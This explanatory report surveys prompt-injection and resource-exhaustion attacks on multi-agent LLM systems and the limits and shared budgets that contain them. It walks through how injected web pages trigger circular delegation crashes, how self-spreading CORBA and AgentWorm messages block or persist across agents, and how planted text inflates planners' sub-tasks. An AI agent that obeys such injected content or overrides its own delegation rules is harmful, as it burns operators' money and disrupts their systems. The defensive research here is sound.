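The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, built their test system with CrewAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents. A dispatcher sends each request to one of five specialists, and the specialists can delegate work to each other. The system has no validator. The attack works as follows:

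1. The user asks for a product's reviews to be read before buying, and the dispatcher gives the task to the shopping agent.
2. A link on the product page takes the shopping agent to the attacker's first page, a fake review site. Its registration form asks for the agent's role and requires a second agent to take part.
3. The shopping agent enters its role and delegates the next step to the research agent.
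4. The research agent opens the attacker's second page, which now names the shopping agent's role. According to the page, the shopping agent has an unfinished survey, and the research agent must hand this task back.
5. The research agent does so while the shopping agent's first delegation is still open.

In CrewAI, a delegation is a tool call that stays open until the other agent answers. When the shopping agent makes another tool call to deal with the survey, its message history contains an earlier, unanswered call. The model provider rejects that history, and the run ends with an error.

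Malla and Siby counted the attack as successful if this error appeared in the log. They didn't report tokens or money, so their success rates don't measure the size of the bill. The crash may even limit the bill, because the calls stop soon after the loop closes. The experiment didn't test software that could handle the second delegation. With such software, the agents might continue, but they would still be passing one task between them, so the number of calls would grow linearly, as it does with retries. The experiment also didn't test software that restarts crashed runs, which could make an operator pay for the same failure repeatedly.

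#### Better prompts helped one model

The researchers ran the attack 12 times for each model and setting, 144 times in all. The table shows how many runs crashed.

| Model | Standard prompts | Hardened prompts | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

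With standard prompts, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs on average across the first three models. The hardened prompts added security rules, such as ignoring instructions found in web content. They almost completely protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but changed the results for the two GPT models by only two runs each, which could be due to chance. Reasoning mode, a CrewAI setting that makes an agent write a plan before it starts, didn't help any of the three vulnerable models.

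Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user about the suspicious request in 92% of its 36 runs and never opened the second page. However, it disclosed its role to the first page every time with standard prompts and in reasoning mode, and withheld it only with hardened prompts. Malla and Siby suspect that a less conspicuous second step could still deceive the model.

The other models rarely raised an alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4 of its 12 runs with hardened prompts and in none of its other runs, and the GPT models never did. The operator would usually see only a technical error, with nothing to connect it to an attack.

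A written rule against circular delegation may not be enough either. The published standard prompt for the file specialist includes an instruction not to hand work back to the agent that delegated it. If the shopping and research agents had the same rule, as seems likely, the attacker's page often overrode it. The orchestrator could enforce such a rule by checking which agent delegated a task before passing it on.

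#### Are several agents easier to attack than one?

The Telephone Loop had no single-agent version because a lone agent has no other agent to delegate to. Malla and Siby compared single agents with teams in two other attacks, using the same tasks, models and tools. One attack used a fake login page to steal a stored password. The other used a forum post to persuade agents to upload data from a live shopping session, which could let the attacker take over the session. Each figure below is the success rate over 36 runs.

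| Model | Password, one agent | Password, team | Session data, one agent | Session data, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Teams were much more vulnerable in some cases but not all. GPT-5.2's lower rate in the second attack is less reassuring than it looks, because in 22 of the 26 failed attacks on GPT teams that the researchers examined, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool.

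The second attack shows how delegation can hide where an instruction came from. The research agent read the forum post, but the file specialist received the upload request from another agent, much as a worker receives a validator's objection.

### CORBA: a message that spreads

In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (February 2025, later in the Findings of ACL 2026) studied a message that can spread through a whole system. An agent that accepts the message repeats it at every later turn and sends it to every agent it can reach directly. Those agents do the same, so the message can eventually reach every connected agent. An agent that only repeats the message does no useful work, and the paper counts it as blocked.

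In the first version of the paper, the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. The agents talked freely and had no task to finish. In each trial, they gave the message to one randomly chosen agent. The researchers compared CORBA with a simpler attack that told an agent to repeat its last action many times and ask others to do the same.

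When ten agents could all read each other's messages, CORBA blocked between 30% and 92% of them, depending on the model and framework. It blocked 61% on average, compared with 47% for the simpler attack, but the simpler attack did better in all six settings with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The advantage was clearer when each agent could reach only certain others. These figures are averages over the four models:

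| Connections between agents | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the simpler attack | Turns until CORBA's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 95% | 75% | 4.0 |
| Cycle | 91% | 52% | 4.9 |
| Chain | 83% | 44% | 6.0 |
| Tree | 80% | 45% | 5.8 |
| Random | 72% | 42% | 6.1 |

In a star, one central agent connects all the others, much as a planner connects its workers. The message can reach every agent in at most two steps, which probably explains why it spread fastest there. But it would have fewer chances to spread in the heat pump system, where workers stop once the validator accepts their drafts, than among CORBA's agents, which kept exchanging messages.

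Blocking agents also doesn't create new ones, so a system of six agents still has six after the message has reached them all. If each makes one call per turn, 20 turns take 120 calls whether the agents are blocked or working normally. The extra compute depends on how long the blocked system keeps running after it should have finished. Zhou and colleagues describe the attack as a waste of computing power, but they measured the share of blocked agents and how fast the attack spread, not the number of tokens used.

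Ordinary safety monitors are poorly suited to catching these messages, which contain nothing violent or otherwise offensive. A monitor based on GPT-4o caught fewer than a quarter of them, and a test for unusual wording barely distinguished them from normal text.

#### Later work on self-spreading messages

More recent studies have other aims, and none appears to repeat CORBA's measurements on current models. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that causes an agent to copy the message into its configuration file. The agent then reads it at the start of every session and passes it on to other agents. Extra compute use that would have been limited to one request could therefore recur in every session.

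*AgentWorm* also finds that a message can't spread indefinitely when each agent has to write it in its own words, because the meaning gradually degrades. The same could happen when a worker paraphrases injected text and a validator paraphrases the worker's version. The injected text would then influence fewer new sub-tasks in each round, unless the orchestrator copied the rejected draft word for word into each new context.

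*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites evidence that models give extra weight to instructions late in their context, especially instructions that resemble direct orders from a user. An orchestrator that adds the validator's objection at the end of the context preserves the caching discount, but it also puts the objection where it may have the most influence.

### HARP: how far a disturbance travels

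*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how one agent's altered output affects the others. The test system handles simulated bank transfers and investments. It has seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance, followed by a final step that approves or rejects each action. The agents use GPT-4o mini.

The researchers ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once with a disturbance such as a lowered risk rating. They then scored how much each agent's output had changed, based on its numbers, wording, account names and recommendation. Their measure of amplification is

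harm amplification = change in all agents' outputs / change in the attacked agents' outputs

With one attacked specialist and no defence, the average change was 0.22 for that specialist and 0.87 for all agents together. The reported amplification of 3.91 describes changes in content, not token use. Some of the change may be ordinary variation, because two runs of the same request rarely produce identical text.

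Attacks that targeted several agents, targeted information they shared, or used a delayed trigger had lower amplification factors, between 1.47 and 1.64, partly because more agents counted as attacked, which raises the denominator. But these attacks did more damage, with an average impact of 0.30 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for attacks on one specialist. A higher amplification factor therefore doesn't mean that an attack is more harmful.

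#### Token cost and a strict checker

*HARP* lists how many tokens each defence uses, but doesn't compare normal and disturbed runs. The unit is unclear, so only ratios between the figures are useful. The most relevant defence is IntegrityGuard, a model that reads each specialist's finished work and blocks results that contradict the evidence. It is similar to a validator, although its purpose is to detect manipulation.

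Without a defence, 58% of the attacks on a single specialist succeeded. IntegrityGuard reduced this to 25%, but the share of legitimate requests the system handled correctly fell from 100% to 67%, and average token use was 1.8 times as high.

Blocking itself may increase token use. In the three scenarios (out of 12) where the fewest legitimate requests got through, between 38% and 56%, the system used 2.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens as without a defence, the three largest increases. The system may have done extra work after each blocked result, much as a planner does after a rejection. However, the figures include IntegrityGuard's own calls, and the three scenarios involved similar attacks on risk checks, so the type of task could also explain the pattern.

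### More sub-tasks don't always cost more

The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to measuring fan-out under attack. The description of one database worker made the planner either split tasks into smaller pieces or add more checks. The planner and all seven workers used DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Effect on the plan | Sub-tasks per request | Tokens per request | Tokens per sub-task | Tasks solved |
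|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.52 million | 0.76 million | 84% |
| Smaller pieces | 6.30 | 1.56 million | 0.25 million | 69% |
| More checks | 3.89 | 3.22 million | 0.83 million | 57% |

Splitting the work into smaller pieces more than tripled the number of sub-tasks but increased token use by only 3%, because each piece took about a third as many tokens. The run still took twice as long. Adding more checks roughly doubled both the number of sub-tasks and the number of tokens. Nearly all the added sub-tasks were checks, which came on top of the original work.

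The description that called for smaller pieces increased the number of sub-tasks with all six planner models tested. It also did so in OWL, another multi-agent system, where the number rose from 3.76 to 5.30 and token use rose by 13%.

These results affect the earlier calculation for the heat pump report, which assumed that every sub-task takes four calls. If a rejected sub-task leads to three new ones that each cost a third as much, the number of sub-tasks triples but the cost of the round stays the same. Let f be the cost of a new sub-task as a fraction of the one it replaces. When the validator rejects everything and the planner creates b new sub-tasks each time, the cost of each round is bf times that of the previous one. It grows exponentially only if

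bf > 1

In the experiment, splitting the work into smaller pieces multiplied total token use by 1.03, and adding more checks multiplied it by 2.12. If each of five rounds of re-planning multiplied token use by the same factor again, the original plan and the five revised plans together would use about 6.5 times the original plan's tokens with smaller pieces and about 80 times with more checks. An attacker who wants to increase the bill would therefore achieve more by demanding extra checks than by demanding smaller pieces.

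This is a projection from a single planning step, since Yu and colleagues didn't test repeated re-planning. The compute per sub-task can't keep falling, because each one needs at least one call to a worker and usually another to a validator, with instructions in both. Once sub-tasks are so small that this overhead makes up most of their compute, adding more of them will increase the total.

### The experiment that is missing

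Research on manipulated checkers in multi-agent systems, like that on single judges, has mostly studied checkers that accept too much. In *PlanFlip* (2026), the attacker tries to get a bad plan past a critic. The system accepted every injected plan without the critic, and between 4% and 69% of them, depending on the model, when the critic was the only defence. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and makes a verifier accept unsupported claims. It also calculates a reproduction number, but for the spread of false claims rather than new sub-tasks.

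*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches the source code of agents for loops that could run forever, a weakness that would let such an attack continue. Its threat model includes an outsider whose document or request causes repeated retries or calls to other agents. It assumes that limits may be missing, switched off or applied to only part of the loop. Finding a possible loop in the code doesn't show that injected text can keep it running. Nguyen and colleagues list attacks that trigger compute-intensive work on several agents at once, but as a threat rather than a measured result.

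The claim that a manipulated validator can make compute use grow exponentially is therefore still an inference. In experiments, web pages have caused a delegation loop that crashed a run, a self-repeating message has blocked most of a small system, and planted text has roughly doubled token use by adding checks. No experiment has shown injected text causing a validator to reject work repeatedly while a planner replaces each rejected sub-task with several new ones.

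To test this directly, researchers would run the same requests with and without the injected text, as *HARP* does with its disturbances. They would count the sub-tasks, calls and tokens in each round, and record how many new sub-tasks the text reaches. Even if the validator rejected everything, three rounds of re-planning in the heat pump example would take 867 calls, so the test need not use much compute.

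## Which limits on turns, depth and fan-out stop the growth?

If an orchestrator limits depth, fan-out and retries, the total number of agent runs is finite, but it can still reach thousands because the limits multiply. The default limits in popular frameworks mostly count the steps in a single run and don't restrict how much happens in each step.

### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
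|---|---|---|
| Turns per agent | Model calls in one agent run | The number of agent runs |
| Retries per sub-task | Attempts at one sub-task | New sub-tasks, each with its own attempts |
| Re-plans per request | Rounds of re-planning | The size of each new plan |
| Fan-out | New sub-tasks or agents from one step | How often that step happens |
| Depth | Levels of delegation | The number of agents on each level |
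| Agents running at once | The speed of spending | The total |
| Total time | How long the request runs | How much work runs in parallel |

A turn limit would have helped in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where a single coding agent reran a test up to 100 times. In the heat pump system, a turn limit stops a worker that keeps opening pages, but the planner can then start another worker with a full set of turns.

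A fan-out limit slows exponential growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose the validator rejects everything, and the planner may create only two new sub-tasks for each rejection instead of three. Five rounds of re-planning then produce 315 sub-tasks in total instead of 1,820, but the total still roughly doubles with each round. Growth becomes linear only if the limit is one new sub-task per rejection, but then the planner can't split work that was too hard for one worker.

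A limit on the number of agents running at once changes how quickly a request spends money. The worst case for the heat pump report with five rounds of re-planning was 7,887 model calls. If each call takes ten seconds and 16 can run at once, the request takes at least 82 minutes. With a limit of four, it takes at least five and a half hours and costs the same, but someone has more time to notice and stop it.

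A concurrency limit combined with a time limit bounds the total number of calls. If each call takes ten seconds, a request limited to 16 simultaneous calls can make at most 2,880 in half an hour. Without the concurrency limit, thousands of calls could start in the first minute. When the time limit is reached, the orchestrator has to cancel the agents that are still working. If it only returns an error to the user, the agents may keep making calls in the background.

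### Local limits multiply

Suppose an orchestrator lets each agent create five sub-tasks, allows three attempts at each one, and permits three levels of delegation below the first agent. The first agent's five sub-tasks can take 15 agent runs. Each of those runs can create five sub-tasks of its own, again with three attempts each, so the second level can have 15 × 15 = 225 runs and the third 3,375. The total is

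1 + 15 + 225 + 3,375 = 3,616 agent runs

If every attempt succeeded the first time, the same tree would have 156 runs, as in the earlier ADaPT example. Allowing three attempts raises the maximum by a factor of 23 rather than three, because each new attempt by an agent can repeat every run below that agent. With a limit of ten turns per agent, the maximum is 36,160 model calls, not counting the validator's calls.

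In general, with b sub-tasks per agent, r attempts at each and d levels below the first agent, the maximum number of runs is

1 + br + (br)² + … + (br)ᵈ

Lowering one limit can therefore have a very different effect from lowering another:

| Change to the example | Maximum agent runs |
|---|---|
| No change | 3,616 |
| Four sub-tasks per agent instead of five | 1,885 |
| Two attempts instead of three | 1,111 |
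| Retries only at the lowest level | 406 |
| Two levels of delegation instead of three | 241 |

Removing a level has the largest effect here, but it also removes the agents that would do the smallest pieces of work. Restricting retries to the lowest level keeps all three levels, but it works only if the orchestrator saves accepted results, so that correcting a mistake near the top doesn't repeat finished work below. Otherwise, rejecting a first-level attempt adds the most compute, since that attempt and everything beneath it can account for 241 runs.

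Developers also differ in how they count depth. The three levels in the *AgentSpawn* proposal include the first agent. If this example counted depth that way, a limit of three would allow 241 runs instead of 3,616. An operator who copies a limit of three from one system to another could be wrong about the maximum number of runs by a factor of 15.

### Counters that start again

A retry limit bounds the total number of attempts only if re-planning can't reset it. Suppose each sub-task gets three attempts. The planner then replaces it with one new sub-task whose counter starts at zero. A validator that rejects everything can keep this system running forever, even though no sub-task exceeds its limit. VeriMAP avoids this because it also limits the whole request to five rounds.

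The orchestrator could instead pass the old count on to the new sub-tasks. That stops the endless chain, but the sub-tasks can still multiply. If each sub-task in the heat pump report records how many times the planner has replaced its ancestors, and the orchestrator allows five replacements, the total can still reach 1,820 sub-tasks because each of the three replacements receives the full remaining allowance. To bound the total more tightly, the orchestrator would have to divide the allowance among them or keep one count for the whole request, as a shared budget does.

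Nested loops create a similar gap. *When Agents Do Not Stop* gives the example of an inner agent that has a turn limit and an outer evaluator that can send its result back. Each time the evaluator does this, the inner agent starts again with all its turns. A developer who looks for a limit in the code will find one, but it doesn't restrict how many times the outer loop repeats.

### Defaults in common frameworks

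LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, lets developers describe an agent system as a graph of steps. In the JavaScript version, a run ends with an error if it exceeds a limit, set by default to 25 "super-steps". A super-step is a round in which all the steps that are ready run in parallel, so it can contain one model call or thousands. Developers can, for example, have the graph start one copy of a worker for each item in a list.

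The number of model calls the limit allows depends on whether the system retries or branches. Suppose the heat pump system plans, works and checks in separate super-steps, and the validator rejects every draft. With plain retries, one super-step of planning and 12 rounds of working and checking use up the 25 super-steps and make 241 model calls. If the planner instead replaces each rejected sub-task with three new ones, the limit allows eight rounds of work, the last of which has 10,935 sub-tasks, and the run makes about 82,000 model calls.

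LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for Python developers who see the error, suggests raising the limit for complex graphs, which can reach it without any fault. Its example sets the limit to 1,000. Raising the limit from 25 to 1,000 lets a retry loop make about 40 times as many calls. If a system triples its open sub-tasks every three super-steps, a limit of 1,000 super-steps is too high to contain its growth in practice.

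A limit that a developer sets may also fail to take effect. One component of LangChain's Python software, documented in LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, rejects any limit below 25 and uses the next configured value or the default instead, so a developer who sets it to ten gets a looser limit than intended. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a post on LangChain's forum, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local computer but had no effect on LangChain's hosting service, where the app still stopped at 25, a stricter limit than intended. This is a single report, but it is a good reason to test a limit where the system will run.

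The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, limits the number of turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that the SDK calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, switches to another agent if the model hands the task over, and continues until it reaches a stopping point. The default limit is ten turns, according to Tessl, which publishes reference material on software libraries.

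That limit applies to a single run. If an outer agent uses another agent as a tool once in each of its ten turns, and the inner agent has its own limit of ten turns, the two can make 110 model calls. The limit doesn't restrict an orchestrator that starts a separate run for every worker. With 1,820 heat pump sub-tasks, the workers alone could make 18,200 calls without any of them exceeding ten turns.

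CrewAI has a comparable limit on an agent's iterations, and AutoGen lets developers set conditions for ending a conversation. But developers can omit or disable these settings. *When Agents Do Not Stop* cites user reports, including one of a CrewAI delegation loop and one of a LangGraph agent that ran until it hit its limit, neither of which involved an attacker.

Ordinary software has had the same difficulty with depth. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a setting that limits the length of a chain of automated tasks in Bubble, a tool for building web applications without code. New applications have had a default limit of ten since July 2024, while older ones have no limit unless their owners turn it on. Bubble recommends a limit that fits the longest chain the developer intends. However, this limit doesn't stop one task from starting 1,000 others, because the longest chain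 then has only one link.

### When an agent writes the program that starts the agents

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with a default depth limit of three and no fixed limit on fan-out. A parent agent looks at its task and writes a short program that starts the sub-agents. Each sub-agent has the same tools as its parent, so it can write a program that starts more.

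The design is for documents with more entries than one agent can examine carefully. One test document has 1,772 labelled entries spread over 536,000 tokens. An ordinary coding agent would typically use a script to search such a document for patterns instead of reading each entry. In the new design, the parent can start one sub-agent per entry or per group of entries. On Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark of questions about long documents, this raised the score from 71.75% for a coding agent to 81.36%, with both using GPT-5.

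Model providers limit how many tools a model can call in one turn, which also limits how many sub-agents a parent can start that way. The program that the parent writes avoids this limit because it runs outside the model call, and its code sets the number of sub-agents. Lumer, Paul and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for legitimate work on thousands of entries. But a limit on one way of starting sub-agents doesn't cover the other.

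The depth limit doesn't cap the bill unless width is limited too. If each agent starts ten others, there are 1,111 agents in total after three levels below the first. If each starts 100, there are 1,010,101. An instruction injected into the document might raise the number of agents, since the parent inspects the document before writing its program, though Lumer, Paul and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't measure token use precisely. They expect most of the recurring cost to come from sub-agents rereading the same context, which caching would make cheaper.

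An orchestrator could keep the flexible design and still limit the total number of agents by counting them as they start. The count would cover every program the parent writes, however many agents the program tries to start. The depth limit of three would then only need to prevent long chains.

### A rule that each agent must keep some of the work

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) conclude in *LCM* that delegation needs no depth limit. Their system, Lossless Context Management, mainly lets an agent work with more text than its context can hold. It also includes a rule to prevent an agent from passing its whole task to a new agent, which passes it on again, so that no agent ever does the work.

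To hand a task to another agent, a sub-agent must fill in two extra fields, one describing the part it is handing over and the other the part it will do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the orchestrator rejects the request and tells it to do the task directly. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each level of delegation must have less to do than the one above, so the chain has to end.

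#### Who checks the declaration?

The sub-agent requesting delegation writes the descriptions of both the work it will keep and the work it will hand over. Ehrlich and Blackman don't describe any way to measure how much work each part contains, or to check later that the sub-agent did the part it kept. A sub-agent could keep "review the result" and hand over everything else. If the orchestrator accepts that, the next agent can do the same, and the chain continues while the work barely shrinks at each level.

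Even honest declarations don't guarantee a useful limit. If each agent keeps 1% of the work it receives, 37% of the original work remains after 100 levels. The remainder keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the argument holds only if there is also a smallest piece of work that an agent can't divide.

Requiring each sub-agent to do a different piece of the work itself would strongly limit the number of sub-agents. Suppose a report has 40 paragraphs, each sub-agent must write at least one, and no two sub-agents receive the same one. There can then be at most 40 sub-agents, whatever the depth or fan-out. An orchestrator could enforce this by keeping the list of paragraphs itself and crossing each one off when an agent claims it.

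A validator breaks that guarantee when it sends work back. A retry assigns the same paragraph again, and asking for further checks adds items to the list. Each new agent might still receive less work than its parent, but the total work left for the request would grow. The rule therefore does little against termination poisoning.

#### Does the rule bound width?

The rule doesn't apply when an agent divides its work among several sub-agents at once. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt this case because the new agents are siblings and don't form a chain. But if sub-agents can also use the parallel tool, an agent could give two others almost the same task it had received, and each of those could do the same. Ten levels down, there would be 1,024 agents, and no agent would have had to declare what work it kept.

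Another tool in the system starts a full sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool again. An agent might use it for a set of software projects, and each sub-agent might then use it for the files in its project. Ehrlich and Blackman report no infinite recursion in their use, probably because each level worked on smaller units. This explanation makes sense for files in a project, since a file contains no further projects, but it is less reassuring for web research, where one source can always lead to several more.

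They also saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which used questions about long documents and had no attacker. This is reasonable evidence that the rule prevents the accident it was designed for, but it doesn't support removing the depth limit from a system whose agents read untrusted pages, especially since the limit takes almost no effort to add.

### How often do real projects lack a limit?

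*When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, examined 6,549 open-source Python agent projects, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, traces the paths in the source code by which an agent's output can lead back to another model or tool call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

IAL-Scan found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects. A language model removed those that seemed harmless, leaving 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them. These were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of all the projects scanned.

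| Type of loop without an effective limit | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or nested runs | 5 | 4 |

LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, calls a model repeatedly until it gets a usable plan. If the code can't read a plan, it ignores the error and tries again, and it also tries again if it rejects the plan. No counter, time limit or token limit stops this loop, so a model that keeps producing bad plans would keep costing money. The number of calls would grow linearly, because each rejection leads to one new call.

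A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA had a similar loop. When the model returned an empty answer, the code added a prompt for a proper one and called the model again. Each attempt made the context a little longer, so token use would grow faster than the number of calls. In Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, the loop was inside the code that connects to one model provider. It ran as long as the model kept calling web search, and a developer looking only at the agent's main program wouldn't have seen it.

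The 0.7% figure is probably too low. When the researchers checked results from two other methods, which covered only the 264 projects, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. When they repeated the filtering step, it kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. IAL-Scan also can't detect an agent that follows its program's rules but makes no progress.

More importantly, an attack on the other projects could still be expensive for their owners. The researchers checked whether a limit existed and covered the loop, not whether it was low enough. A LangGraph system with a limit of 1,000 super-steps would pass, and so would the example with 3,616 agent runs. The researchers also didn't run the loops to measure their cost, but judged from the code that 65 of the 68 could run up charges for model calls.

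### Limits that end with the session

Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looked for a related weakness in 20 widely used open-source agents. Their tool, AgentDoS, writes ordinary-looking requests that make an agent use as much memory or disk space as possible, then checks whether the agent stops responding. It found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the agents. Public vulnerability databases have assigned identifiers to 15 of these vulnerabilities.

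These results show how limits fail, but not how many agents have weak spending limits, because the attacks fill up the operator's machine and don't aim to increase the number of model calls. One agent allowed about ten messages per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which kept a file to roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could open a new session, which reset the message count, and download another. About 34 downloads would fill the 10 GB disk that the researchers used when an agent's developers had specified no minimum.

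AutoGPT's developers fixed a similar problem by limiting each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and by having the software delete the folder when the task ended. The folder limit also restricts the combined size of many small downloads, which a limit on file size alone would not. Ten simultaneous tasks could still use 10 GB in total.

Sometimes an agent stops only because its context is full. Luo and colleagues found one potential weakness that an attacker couldn't exploit because the conversation would have exceeded the model's context first. Relying on this limit is expensive. A heat pump worker that adds 3,000 tokens per call would fill a context of one million tokens after 334 calls, having read about 167 million tokens in total. At the Claude Opus 4.8 prices given earlier, that input would cost about $88 even with caching. Systems that shorten old text, such as Codex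 and the one by Ehrlich and Blackman, don't stop when the context fills.

A limit on each request does not limit how many requests an attack can reach. If 200 users ask about Polish heat pump subsidies and a worker opens the same injected page each time, every request can use its full allowance. With a maximum of 3,616 agent runs per request, the 200 requests could start up to 723,200 runs without any of them exceeding its limit. The operator could not recover the money spent on tokens for those runs.

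## How does a shared budget cap spending, and what does it cost honest tasks?

All agents working on a request draw on one shared budget, however deep or wide the tree of agents grows. The orchestrator refuses any model call that the remaining budget can't cover. This caps spending even if a manipulated validator rejects everything, but an honest request that needs more than its budget also fails.

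### A fund that agents can divide but not copy

Limits on turns, depth and fan-out multiply because each new agent gets a fresh allowance. With a shared budget, a new agent's allowance comes out of its parent's.

Suppose the agent covering the Polish part of the heat pump report has 60,000 tokens left. It creates three children to cover sales, the subsidy and next year's outlook, gives each 15,000 tokens and keeps 15,000. A worker run of three calls reads 12,000 tokens, so each child has enough for a run and a draft. If injected text then leads the subsidy child to split its whole balance among three new agents, each gets 5,000 tokens, too few for a full run. Splitting again would leave about 1,667 tokens per agent. The agents can't spend more than 60,000 tokens in total, however many there are.

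Wang expresses this rule as an inequality. If an agent holds a balance B, spends s itself and gives its children balances B₁, B₂ and so on, then

s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B

The same rule applies to every descendant, so everything the tree spends comes out of the first balance, and no token counts twice. Total spending stays within that balance no matter how many levels or children the tree has. Wang's fund consists of permitted risk of harm, with a separate limit for computing costs, but the argument holds for any quantity that agents can divide and can't copy.

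Suppose the workers on the heat pump report share a budget of 120,000 tokens, enough for ten runs. If the validator rejects everything and each rejection creates three new sub-tasks, the budget runs out during the first round of re-planning. The workers complete ten sub-tasks instead of the 1,820 in the earlier worst case.

The rule only works if the software enforces it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's whenever one agent hands work to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could give a child −50 and end up with 150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. The library also prevents a parent with a limited budget from creating a child with an unlimited one.

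*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) instead counts each agent's resource use against its own limit and the limits of all its ancestors. A parent with a limit of 60,000 tokens could then let each of three children use up to 30,000, because its own limit would still hold their combined use to 60,000. A child with a harder task could use tokens that its siblings didn't need, but it could also leave them with too few.

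The budget tree can extend above a single request. If all requests draw on one daily budget, that budget also limits the damage when 200 users' requests lead to the same injected page.

### Why agents have to reserve money before they spend it

The orchestrator can calculate the exact cost of a call only when the call ends. If several agents start at the same time, each may read a balance that the others are about to spend.

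*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with three agents and a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent estimated that its call would cost up to 31 units, saw that 60 were available and made the call. Each call cost 23 units, so the agents spent 69 in total. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works and not how often it occurs in practice. Khan also collected 110 public reports of budget overruns and missing budget controls, and classified 11 of them as delegation problems.

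The solution is to reserve the maximum cost before each call, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. The first agent reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, and the orchestrator refuses the other two. When the call ends, the orchestrator returns the eight units that the agent didn't use. Khan compared this with giving each agent a separate share:

| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
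|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, make the call, then record the cost | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Reserve from a common fund | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Reserve from separate equal shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Reserve from separate equal shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

Splitting a budget of 60 units equally gave each of the three calls 20, too little for a reservation of 31. All three calls ran only when the budget was well above what they would actually use.

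Reservations for language models are often much larger than actual use, because the orchestrator has to allow for the longest possible answer. The heat pump worker's third call has 7,000 tokens of input. If the model may write up to 16,000, the orchestrator reserves 23,000, but a call that produces a 1,000-token draft uses only 8,000. Five workers making this call at the same time would reserve 115,000 tokens and use 40,000. Unused reservations aren't billed, but they limit how many agents can work at once and can block the last calls of a nearly finished task.

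Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the input tokens exactly before each call brought reservations close to the actual cost, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

Some tools check the total after each call instead of reserving budget beforehand. Khan tested two of these, along with three frameworks that only limit the number of steps, on a task that kept retrying under a cap of two cents. All five setups exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's reservation system never did. A check after the call can't stop the call that breaks the cap. The excess is small if calls are short, but a call with a million input tokens costs $5 at the Claude Opus 4.8 prices given earlier. Sixteen agents could each make one before the orchestrator checked the total, spending $80.

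Reservations also fail if the assumed maximum is too low. Khan warns that providers bill some models' hidden reasoning tokens even when these exceed the caller's output limit. If a connection breaks, the orchestrator may have no record of whether the provider completed the call. Zhang's system then charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and returns the money only if it can confirm that the call never started. Without this rule, repeated connection failures could hide real spending.

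### Budgets passed down by contract

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Ye and Tan propose giving each agent a contract that sets its budget, deadline and criteria for success. An agent can issue contracts to others, but those contracts' budgets can't total more than its own. The system holds back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises, and agents that finish early return their unused budget to a common pool. Most of the eight agent frameworks they compared could limit tokens, but none had such a rule for delegated budgets.

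In a test with 50 research topics and three agents in sequence, the budgets allocated to the agents never added up to more than the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system measured each call's token use only afterwards, so it could block the next call but not the one that went over. In Khan's later test, the same framework stayed within its cap by checking before each call, as did Khan's own system and an ordinary counter with correct reservations.

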